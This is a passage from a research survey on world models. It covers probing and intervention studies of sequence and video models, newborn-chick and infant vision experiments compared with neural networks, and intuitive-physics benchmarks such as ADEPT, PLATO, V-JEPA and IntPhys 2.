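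Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained the failure of the linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes succeed when trained on those labels. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot combine these two facts to give the colour. A nonlinear probe can, so the earlier nonlinear probes were probably computing colour from them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer model.

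Legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. So Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same place, a model that represents the place correctly should allow the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If two routes lead to different places, the model should allow, after each route, the continuations that are possible only from that place.

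Vafa and colleagues trained the Manhattan navigation models mentioned earlier on turn-by-turn directions for shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes, or random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and probes recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But their compression scores were only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 respectively, against 1 for a perfect model. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of each model's chosen turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of journeys with 75% of turns replaced. The researchers concluded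 that the models could navigate well with incoherent maps.

Later work contradicts part of that conclusion for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the model's internal activity. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from this activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In a test on 200 scenes, the model then chose the right move from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

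Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the way the model keeps track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activity, which is called superposition. Late in a long journey, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction can take its place. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of long test journeys without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. The two models trained on shortest routes had much worse maps, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passing the same 90% test, so the original conclusion fits them better. Bad routes showed that all these models were unreliable, but researchers had to inspect the models' activity to tell whether a model lacked a map or had lost track of its position.

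Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test that looks at what a trained model learns next. Their inductive-bias probe trains the model further on many small, artificial datasets. In the simplest version, each true state of the world gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the model sees the labels of only a few examples. The researchers then compare its predictions for pairs of new inputs:

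respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 1 scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. The states could be the possible arrangements of the cube and the ball. A model that organises pictures by arrangement should extend a label to new pictures of the same arrangement, even if the colours and lighting differ.

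Vafa and colleagues applied a more general version, the inductive-bias probe, to a transformer that accurately predicted planets' orbits. After further training on a small number of gravitational forces, the transformer predicted forces that fitted no sensible law, and the apparent law changed with the sample of solar systems. Othello models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same state. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model alongside its accurate map, so this tendency does not prove that a model lacks a finer representation. The probe measures what a model readily learns from its existing representations, and a model that uses a fact for its original task may still fail to apply it to a new task.

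### One interface for different world models

World models vary widely in design, and researchers have had to rewrite their tools for each one. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, software that gives different models a common interface. Every model must provide four operations: encoding an observation, advancing the internal state, supplying a starting state, and drawing a sample from the encoder's output. It can also declare optional parts, such as a decoder that produces images or a component that chooses actions. The same code then applies probes, patching, sparse autoencoders and surprise scores to every model. Researchers can also replay a recorded sequence with part of the model's activity changed and see how the predicted future differs.

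The software includes versions of nine models, but its developers have tested it in depth only on I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden image regions. They ranked visible patches by the model's attention to them and by integrated gradients, an estimate of each patch's contribution to the prediction. The two rankings agreed weakly, and in three of four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Attention may therefore be a poor guide to which patches matter to the prediction, though integrated gradients is also only an estimate. The interface makes it easier to run the same test on a slot model and a patch model, but their internal numbers still have different meanings, so each model needs its own baselines.

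### An order of work for an audit

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a robot's vision model represents which of two objects is nearer, and whether the robot's planner uses this information. The engineer should first state the property precisely, because "nearer to the camera" and "nearer to the robot's arm" are different properties. Othello-GPT shows how much the choice of labels can matter. The engineer should also predict how the property affects behaviour, for example that the robot will reach for the other object if the represented order changes.

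Next, the engineer chooses baselines, before any results can influence the choice. They include the majority answer, the same probe trained on raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network, and a control task. The engineer can then train linear probes on every layer, using several random starting points and data splits, and try a nonlinear probe only if the linear ones fail. Barez and colleagues recommend most of these precautions.

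If a probe beats its baselines, the engineer should delete the information it found, patch in the opposite order from another scene, and compare both edits with random ones of the same size. The robot's choice should change as predicted, while its behaviour towards other objects stays the same. Finally, the engineer should repeat the tests on scenes unlike the training data. The taxi model's position signal was weakest late in journeys with a long distance remaining, which made up only 0.1% of its ordinary test data.

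Slots could shorten the probing and the intervention, because the engineer would have seven vectors to search instead of 256 and could replace one object's slot without finding all its patches. But the engineer would first have to use the masks to find the right slot in each picture, and replacing that slot would change more than intended if it also held information about other objects. Feature maps save less work because they show roughly which positions to examine but not what each channel represents.

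Neither kind of structure shortens the other steps. Slot models may need the new scenes most because they may split or merge objects in them.

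## What chicks, infants and networks learn from limited visual experience, 2013 to 2026

Comparing an infant with a network usually provides little evidence about innateness, because their visual experience differs. If a network trained on a million photographs outperforms a baby, the reason could be the photographs, the architecture or both. A fairer test gives an animal and a network the same restricted input, then the same task. Any difference in performance must then come from what each started with or how it learns. If a network with no built-in knowledge of objects does as well as the animal, the input contained enough information to learn the task, and the animal's success is no longer good evidence of innate knowledge. If the network fails where the animal succeeds, the animal has something the network lacks, though this could be a better way of learning rather than innate knowledge.

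Newly hatched chicks suit this test because they can walk on their first day and live without a parent, in surroundings that experimenters control completely. They also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see soon after hatching and trying to stay near it. Experimenters therefore don't need to train a chick to find out which of two objects it recognises.

### Chicks raised with a single object

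In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) studied 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white plastic chamber 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. The only objects the chicks saw appeared on monitors on two opposite walls. Even their food was loose grain, which has no fixed shape. During the first week, one monitor at a time showed a virtual object about 8 cm long, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one monitor showed this object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object than near the unfamiliar one.

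The chicks were correct in 79% of trials with the familiar view and 69% with new views, where chance is 50%. Rotating one of these objects could change its image more than swapping it for the other object, so matching images would not have been enough to recognise it. Wood concluded that newborn brains contain mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle.

Chicks can recognize an object from new views after even less visual experience. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) showed each of ten chicks only three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed once a second. The chicks later chose their object in 59% of trials with new views. In these trials, the unfamiliar object always faced the way the familiar one had in the first week, which made the two harder to tell apart.

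But not every kind of experience is enough. Chicks raised with line drawings performed at chance after more than 100 hours of seeing them, according to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*. Other chicks failed to recognise objects from new angles if the objects had moved too fast or too jerkily during learning. These failures show that chicks do not hatch with a finished ability to recognise any object they meet.

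### Convolutional networks in a virtual chamber

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, where a virtual agent wandered around with a camera on its head. The camera recorded 10,000 small images for each of the chicks' four rearing conditions. They trained each 18-layer convolutional network on one condition, from random weights and without labels. They then froze the networks and trained a linear probe to tell the two objects apart.

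When the probe was trained on 10 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, every network did at least as well as the chicks. When it was trained on only one or two, the networks that had learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of an image still did about as well as the chicks. The designers had built in convolution and a set of harmless alterations (crops, mirror images and colour changes), and the networks learned everything else from views of one object.

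*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also tested untrained networks to find out how much convolution contributed. A probe scored 60.1% on an untrained network with ten layers and 76.1% on one with 34. The best training method raised the ten-layer network to 88.9% but added only 4.2 points to the 34-layer one, which suggests that built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other.

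An untrained network outscoring the chicks also suggests that the test was too easy. The probe was trained on labelled pictures of both objects, often from 11 viewpoint ranges, whereas a chick had seen one object from one range. Pandey and colleagues therefore added a harder test, replacing the probe with a decoder that learned to redraw only the object the chick had seen, from the same viewpoint range. They counted the network as recognising the object if the decoder redrew it more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of four transformers passed. In another experiment, a four-layer convolutional network scored 52.5% before training and 77.2% afterwards, so nearly all of its success came from learning.

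The networks also tended to do poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Across the 12 viewpoint ranges, nearly all the networks that learned from the order of the images matched the chicks' average scores about as closely as a typical chick did. This is better evidence of similarity than an overall score, but the chicks and the networks may both rely on small features of the objects rather than on their three-dimensional shape. Justin Wood, who ran the original chick experiment, also worked on the 2024 paper, which revises his conclusion by proposing that newborn brains have general machinery for learning from changes over time.

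### Transformers that learn from the order of events

Convolution might still have been essential, so Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers on 80,000 images from the virtual chamber. They used no labels and no altered copies. The training objective made each image's vector similar to those of the next two images, which covered about 300 milliseconds in all, and different from those of other images. For image t with vector zₜ, it minimised

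lossₜ = −log [(exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σₖ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ)]

where s measures the similarity of two vectors, k runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.5. Suppose an image's similarity to the next two is 0.9 and 0.8, and its similarity to two unrelated images is 0.1 and 0. The fraction is 11.0/13.2 and the loss is 0.18. If the similarity to both unrelated images were 0.8, the loss would rise to 0.64. Giving every image the same vector is therefore a poor solution, and the network has to find features that persist from one moment to the next but differ between scenes.

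The transformers matched or beat the chicks when the probe could learn from 11 ranges. A convolutional network with the same objective scored 7.3 points higher than these transformers and 19.6 points higher than another kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the video. Convolution improved performance in this task but was not necessary.

The chicks probably had more data than the networks. If a chick sleeps half the time and takes in a new image every tenth of a second while awake, it receives about 430,000 images on its first day. The transformers had 80,000 images, though they went through them 100 times.

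Pandey and colleagues describe the transformer as having no hardcoded knowledge of objects or space. That is nearly true of its architecture, apart from the patches and shared weights, but the training objective relies on successive views usually showing the same things. It works because objects persist and move continuously, so it contains a weak version of one of Spelke's principles. The experimenters also helped by keeping objects in view. Lee and colleagues discarded images in which no object appeared, and in the 2024 experiments the agent kept its gaze on the object as it walked, whereas a chick has to find the object for itself. Since Spelke argued that learners must pick out objects before they can learn about them, these experiments leave part of her argument untested.

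### From colour to shape

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether networks group new objects by shape, a broader ability than recognising a familiar object. The 16 test objects combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers produced the most similar vectors for objects of the same colour. After training on images from a virtual chamber with a single rotating object, transformers with three, six or nine layers grouped the new objects by shape instead, but a one-layer transformer did not.

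The researchers then restricted what the agent could see. Shuffling the images prevented the transformers from learning shape. Keeping the agent's head still, or moving the agent instantly from place to place, left most of them only partly sensitive to shape. In one comparison, nine of ten three-layer transformers learned shape when the agent explored freely, but only four of ten did when it could jump from side to side but not approach the object. Convolutional networks learned shape under all these restrictions except shuffling. Their built-in structure made up for the lack of varied views, as it had for a shortage of photographs on ImageNet.

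The transformers in these experiments were trained partly on greyscale copies of images and copies with randomly altered colours, which helped them rely less on colour. To see which alterations mattered, Pandey and colleagues trained transformers on video from cameras worn by adults. Without alterations, the networks still grouped objects by colour. Greyscale or altered colours helped reduce this, but blurring, cropping and mirroring did not.

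An artificial retina could do the same job. It kept colour only in a small central area, roughly as the human eye does, and turned the rest grey. Transformers with more than one layer learned shape from these images, but failed when the coloured area was much larger. So the network needed something that weakened colour, but not a built-in concept of shape. In animals, evolution could have supplied that weakening through the eye. The experiments show that this combination of learning, movement and eyes is sufficient for shape perception, but not that it is necessary or that chicks learn this way.

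### Video from a child's camera

Human infants see many objects, and researchers cannot control what they see from birth, so Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used recordings of ordinary life in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). They trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals over two years. Their best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, and training on video from two other children gave similar results.

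However, their representations were less centred on objects than those of networks trained on all of ImageNet. This is probably because photographers usually centre their pictures on a chosen object, whereas a toddler's camera records floors, walls and half-visible furniture. Some of the object structure in a network trained on photographs may therefore come from the photographers' choices. The comparison with children is also less exact than the one with chicks, because 200 hours is only about 2% of two years' waking experience, assuming the child was awake for 12 hours a day, and the network could not control where the camera pointed or pick anything up.

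### Geometry without lessons

Core knowledge theorists also consider some geometry innate. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, including Spelke, tested the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, many of whom had little or no schooling. In each problem, participants saw six images, five of which shared a property such as parallel lines, and had to point to the odd one out. The Mundurucu did better than chance on 39 of 43 concepts.

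Researchers can give a network the same problems by comparing its vectors for the six images and choosing the one least similar to the others. Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues tested convolutional networks in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, and the best was right 40% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. American children aged three to six beat chance on 27 of the 43 concepts, or 62.8%. The paper describes the network's 40% as far below that 62.8%, although the children's figure is a share of concepts, not of correct answers.

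The children's accuracy was actually 37.7%, according to *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2025), so the convolutional network was about as accurate as they were. Two transformers, a ViT (46.7%) and DINOv2 (48.9%), did better than the children but much worse than the Mundurucu (65.3%) and American adults (85.1%). The same classes of concept were easy or hard for the transformers and the children, with correlations above 0.9, although there were only seven classes. No network got more than a third of the symmetry problems right.

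Nobody had taught these networks geometry, so some sensitivity to it can come from learning about ordinary pictures. This weakens the claim that such sensitivity has to be innate. But it doesn't show that a child's experience is enough to learn it, because the ViT had trained on 14 million images and DINOv2 on 142 million, which is nothing like what a child sees.

### Brain scans at two months

Brain scans can reveal categories before infants' behaviour does. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 awake two-month-olds as they watched pictures from 12 categories, and obtained usable data from 101. For each brain region, they measured how similar the activity patterns were for every pair of pictures. They then tested whether the patterns for animate things were more similar to each other than to the patterns for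 inanimate things.

In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise objects, the correlation with the division between animate and inanimate things was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, after controlling for size, elongation, colour and compactness. Infants do not show the distinction in their looking behaviour until about ten months. Rubber ducks grouped with the animate things at every age, so the division may partly reflect which things look like animals.

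The infants' patterns also resembled those in a deep neural network. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the features behind them can be learned from the statistics of visual input. Learning could therefore explain the patterns, but two-month-olds have both weeks of visual experience and whatever structure they were born with. As Nature Asia (2026) points out, the scans do not establish how much of this organisation comes from experience.

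The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that another region, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, developed later. This region supports shape perception and showed no sign of categories at two months. Rhodri Cusack, one of the researchers, suggested that its development may depend on infants learning to reach for and grasp things. If so, a network trained only on video lacks an important part of an infant's experience.

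### Chicks in a world with impossible events

Nativists can accept all the network results and still doubt that animals learn these abilities from experience, since a chick may produce the same behaviour in a different way. To test this, experimenters need an environment in which learning and built-in knowledge lead to different behaviour.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues first raised eight chicks with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. In the tests, the object either moved behind one of two screens, or a screen slid in front of it and carried it away. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks stayed closer to the correct screen when the object had moved by itself, and seven did when a screen had carried it.

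The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other, and four more in a normal world. The first group saw the switch thousands of times and never saw a normal event. They still waited by the screen that the object had gone behind, as the chicks from the normal world did. A learner that only adapted to what it saw should have gone to the other screen.

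Four chicks is a small sample, even with many trials each. The chicks could also have behaved this way by approaching the last place they saw their object, without expecting anything about hidden objects. The trials with the sliding screen count against that explanation, but the chicks in those trials had never lived in the switching world.

Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks could learn to expect object permanence before they see anything, without an inherited rule about objects. Like mice, chicks have waves of retinal activity before they can see, and these waves are connected patches that follow continuous paths. Connections between neurons also change according to the timing of their activity, which favours links between events that occur close together in time. The waves and this form of learning could together train the expectation, and a critical period might then make it hard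 to change. On this account, the learning rule and some of the training data are products of evolution. Visual experience still matters, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

In their 2024 comparison, Pandey and colleagues suggest training networks on simulated retinal waves before training them on views of the chicks' world. Training such networks in the switching world would test the account directly. If only the networks exposed to the waves continued to predict that the object would be behind the original screen, the waves would be a plausible source of the chicks' expectation. If all the networks learned the switch, chicks would have to differ from them in some other way, perhaps in when their brains stop learning.

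## Models tested for surprise at impossible events, 2013 to 2026

Experimenters must infer a chick's or an infant's expectations from where it goes or how long it looks. With a network that predicts video, they can measure how far its prediction differs from what happened. Since 2013, researchers have built models of everyday physics with less and less structure fixed in advance. The earliest had the laws of motion built in, while V-JEPA, from 2024, has no object module. Researchers have tested most of these models with some version of the rotating-screen test that Baillargeon and colleagues gave infants.

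### From looking time to prediction error

The usual procedure is to show a model some frames of video, have it predict what comes next, and measure the error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define surprise at time t as

surpriseₜ = ‖prediction from C frames − encoding of the next M frames‖₁

The prediction and the encoding are lists of numbers, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between them. Averaging this sum over all starting times gives one score for the video. The experimenter then scores a matched video that differs only in whether something impossible happens. The model gets the pair right if the impossible video has the higher score, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right on average.

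The matching matters because a video can be hard to predict for many reasons. When Garrido and colleagues tested object permanence, impossible videos scored about 0.57 on average and possible ones about 0.56, but the standard deviation within each group was between 0.012 and 0.016, so a score of 0.565 alone would be weak evidence either way. The difference was much clearer within matched pairs, where the impossible video scored 0.008 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

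Test designers also try to rule out shortcuts. IntPhys, a benchmark that Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses sets of four videos. In a simplified set, two of the videos show possible events. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and is still there when the screen drops. In the other, there is never a ball. Swapping their endings produces two impossible videos made of the same frames, so a model can't succeed by reacting to individual frames that look odd.

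### Physics engines and object lists

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge physical scenes with a mental version of a video game's physics engine, and built a model that judged whether towers of blocks would fall. As *Life and Understanding* describes it, the model ran an existing software library for simulating rigid bodies many times with random variation and treated the runs as statistical samples. If a tower fell in 70 of 100 runs, the model would give it a 70% chance of falling. People's predictions match those of noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, although *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that sufficiently general rules might do equally well. The 2013 model received a list of the blocks, so it did not have to find objects in a picture.

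*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019), by Smith, Mei and colleagues including Elizabeth Spelke, introduced ADEPT, a model that connects a physics engine to video. A trained perception network divides each frame into objects and lists each one's type, size, location, velocity and rotation. ADEPT uses only two shapes, a thin slab for screens and an ellipsoid for everything else. A particle filter then keeps many alternative versions of the scene, called particles, each with its own list of objects. The physics engine simulates every particle forward in time, and particles that fit the next frame gain weight.

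An ordinary engine gives impossible events almost no probability, which would leave the filter with no usable particle after one occurred. ADEPT therefore occasionally redraws at random whether an object exists or how fast it is moving. Its surprise at a new frame is

surprise = −log Σₘ wₘ · p(frame | particle m)

where wₘ is the weight of particle m. Suppose a ball is behind a screen and 98% of the weight is on particles that contain the ball, with 2% on particles in which it has vanished. The screen drops and nothing is there. If the chance of seeing nothing is 0.001 when the ball exists and 0.9 when it doesn't, the sum is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.019, and the surprise is 4.0. Had the ball been there, the surprise would have been about 0.02. Afterwards, 95% of the weight is on particles without the ball, so ADEPT has both registered a violation and recorded what it was.

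Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with networks that did not represent objects explicitly, using eight scenarios from infant research, including the rotating screen. Only ADEPT distinguished violations from matched controls at above-chance rates in all eight, and its rates were similar to those of human adults. None of the test objects had appeared in its training videos, which contained no collisions. But the programmers had supplied the laws of motion, so ADEPT's success does not show whether a model could learn them.

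### Objects supplied, physics learned

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) introduced PLATO, a model that uses object representations but no physics engine. With each frame, PLATO receives masks that show the true outline of every object and track its identity across frames. One network compresses each masked object into 16 numbers. A second network, which has a separate memory for each object and computes interactions between objects, learns to predict every object's numbers in the next frame.

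The researchers also trained "flat" models that represented the whole scene with a single vector. One used a vector of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and had about four million more weights than PLATO in the part that makes predictions. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. "Unchangeableness" is the rule that properties such as shape stay the same, and "directional inertia" is the rule that moving things change direction only as physics allows.

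| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

Object structure made little difference to average accuracy on directional inertia but a large difference on solidity and persistence. PLATO needed only 50,000 short training videos, about 28 hours in total, to reach an average of 75%. When its second network was untrained, it showed no effect, so the masks alone did not produce the result. The trained model also passed three of ADEPT's tests without retraining, including two versions of the rotating screen.

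These results support the claim that object structure improves performance, but they are weaker evidence that models need it. In earlier trials by Piloto and colleagues, the gap between PLATO and the flat models was much smaller when the training events resembled the test events. Object structure may therefore help mainly when a model has to generalise to events unlike those it was trained on. PLATO was also given perfect masks, so its results do not show how a learner picks out objects, which was Spelke's question.

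### V-JEPA

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, is a vision transformer that cuts video into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep. It receives no masks and has no slots. During training, the researchers hide large regions of a video, and the model predicts an encoding of the hidden part from the visible part. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, produces the target encoding. The surprise score uses the same calculation, with future frames in place of hidden regions, so the model needs no further training for the test.

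Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos. V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (a larger simulated set covering ten properties) and 62% on InfLevel (which uses filmed scenes). Because some videos contain accidental cues, they also tested untrained copies of the network. On GRASP's test of whether objects need support, for example, untrained networks averaged 58%. V-JEPA was the only model that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three sets. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, scored only slightly above the untrained networks, as did two large models that answer questions in text.

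The scores varied widely between properties. The researchers trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA and compared them with 20 untrained networks. On IntPhys, the trained copies averaged 84% to 86% for permanence, continuity and constancy of shape, against 51% to 52% for the untrained networks. On GRASP, they reached 98% for support and 75% for gravity, but only 62% for inertia. They showed no significant gain for solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. They also showed none for gravity and solidity on InfLevel, but those tests depend on an earlier clip that doesn't fit in V-JEPA's short memory, so the results don't show whether it learned those properties.

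V-JEPA can learn from video with little variety. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every property on IntPhys when it was trained on a 128-hour sample of online tutorial videos, which is less visual experience than a four-month-old has had. But the training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, repeating the 128 hours about 2,000 times.

The scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy for each property. Infants don't know in advance which property an experimenter will test. Using two context frames for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

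### The argument over hardwired core knowledge

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. Their evidence is good for object permanence, continuity and shape in simple scenes. V-JEPA has some built-in structure, including patches, shared weights and a code for position in space and time, but none of it is specific to objects. A network therefore does not need an object module to learn these regularities.

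The evidence does not support the conclusion for all of core knowledge. Solidity and contact are among Spelke's principles, but V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low, that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. Any of these might be right, but until a similar model learns about solidity, the evidence covers only some of Spelke's principles.

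Several of the same researchers soon built a harder test. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 realistic videos covering permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, their term for objects keeping their shape and structure. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. Models that had done well on the old benchmark fell to near chance:

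| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned encodings | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned encodings | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |

People scored 96.4%, although they judged each video separately, which is harder than comparing a matched pair. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the largest current models would do. Cosmos's result on the old benchmark weakens the claim by Garrido and colleagues that predicting learned encodings is key, because Cosmos predicts compressed images produced by a system designed to reconstruct them.

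Bordes and colleagues point to memory as one possible cause of the drop, since these models process only a short run of frames at a time and may lose track of a hidden object before it should reappear. A model could therefore fail even if it had learned that objects persist. Still, an expectation that disappears when the camera moves or the object stays hidden longer is much narrower than the principle Spelke describes.

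Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether V-JEPA had been learning from the wrong kind of video by training it on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. The V-JEPA that had passed the older test after training on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours, scored 52%. Su and colleagues propose that models may also need information about an agent's own movements and actions.

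That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because when every model scores near chance, the test can't distinguish good training data from bad. A model whose memory is too short would also fail whatever video it was trained on. Su and colleagues note that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. Their results do count against the idea that more of the usual video will solve the problem by itself. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) reports a similar limit for a video generator, whose scores on reasoning tasks levelled off below human performance as its training set grew.

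More recent scores on IntPhys 2 come from probes trained to tell possible from impossible videos. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (November 2026) reported that a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 57.9% on new scenes. A probe on VideoMAEv2 scored 49.2%, and one on simple statistics such as colour and frame-to-frame change scored 50.0%. A linear probe can therefore extract only a little information from V-JEPA 2 about whether these events are possible.

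### What prediction error responds to

A high surprise score may reflect an impossible event or merely one that is hard to predict. Hristov and colleagues separated the two by simulating a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a platform with a hole, then either stops at the level of the platform or keeps falling. Each outcome is normal with one platform and impossible with the other, because the ball cannot stop over a hole or pass through a solid platform.

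V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether the platform was solid or had a hole. Someone who tested only the platform with the hole would have concluded that the model expects unsupported things to fall, while someone who tested only the solid one would have concluded that it expects balls to pass through platforms. The error varied with the ball's motion, not with whether the event was physically possible. Bogartz and colleagues had raised the same kind of objection to the rotating-screen experiment.

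Hristov and colleagues then set a threshold above which a video would count as impossible. This threshold flagged about 69% of the normal videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the solid platform. Averaged over normal and impossible videos, accuracy was 80.7% with the hole and 27.1% without it. In a separate test on a smaller V-JEPA 2, freezing a video on a single frame usually raised the error, and changing the colours throughout lowered it.

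A model can choose correctly within a matched pair for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and moments in which each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole video. They tested an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA trained on video from infants' head cameras, using 150 pairs from PLATO's test set. The whole-video error gave the right answer for 66 pairs, but for 19 of those the error in the marked region gave the wrong one. For another 24 pairs, only the marked region gave the right answer. The two scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs at this stage and on about 11% by the end of training.

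### What an inspector sees after an error

If a robot's video model is ADEPT and it reports high surprise when a screen drops, an engineer can look for the reason by reading the particles before and after the event. In the example above, they would show that the model had predicted a ball in a certain place and now assigns a 95% probability that it no longer exists. The engineer can check that explanation against the video.

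ADEPT's explanation can still be wrong. If its perception network failed to detect a ball in plain view, ADEPT would record that the ball had vanished, and finding the reason would mean inspecting an ordinary neural network. ADEPT can also describe only the violations its designers allowed for, which are changes in an object's existence or velocity. It could not represent a cube turning into a cone behind the screen, because it treats both as ellipsoids.

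PLATO gives less detail. It predicts each object separately, and its decoder can turn each prediction into a picture, so an engineer could compare the expected ball with the real one. Piloto and colleagues also found that PLATO's surprise rose at the moment each video became impossible. But each object's code is 16 unlabeled numbers, none of which stands for "exists" or "solid". Slot-based world models offer roughly the same detail, except that PLATO's masks guarantee one object per code.

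V-JEPA's standard output is one surprise value per video. An engineer can break it down into a map of errors by patch and time, as Xu and Cai did, and see whether the error is concentrated where a missing ball should have been. The map shows where the prediction failed, but not whether the model stopped representing the ball, predicted it would move elsewhere or responded to a shadow. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking for a representation of the ball inside the network.

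An engineer could instead have a model output its hypothesis. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a benchmark, VisPhyWorld, in which a model must rebuild a scene as simulator code that people can run and check. The code is as explicit as ADEPT's object list, but it may not match the process behind the model's other predictions.

### Physical variables inside video models

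Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked inside V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 for the quantities a physics engine would use. They trained probes on every layer to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. On videos of a single rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the depth where accuracy had jumped.

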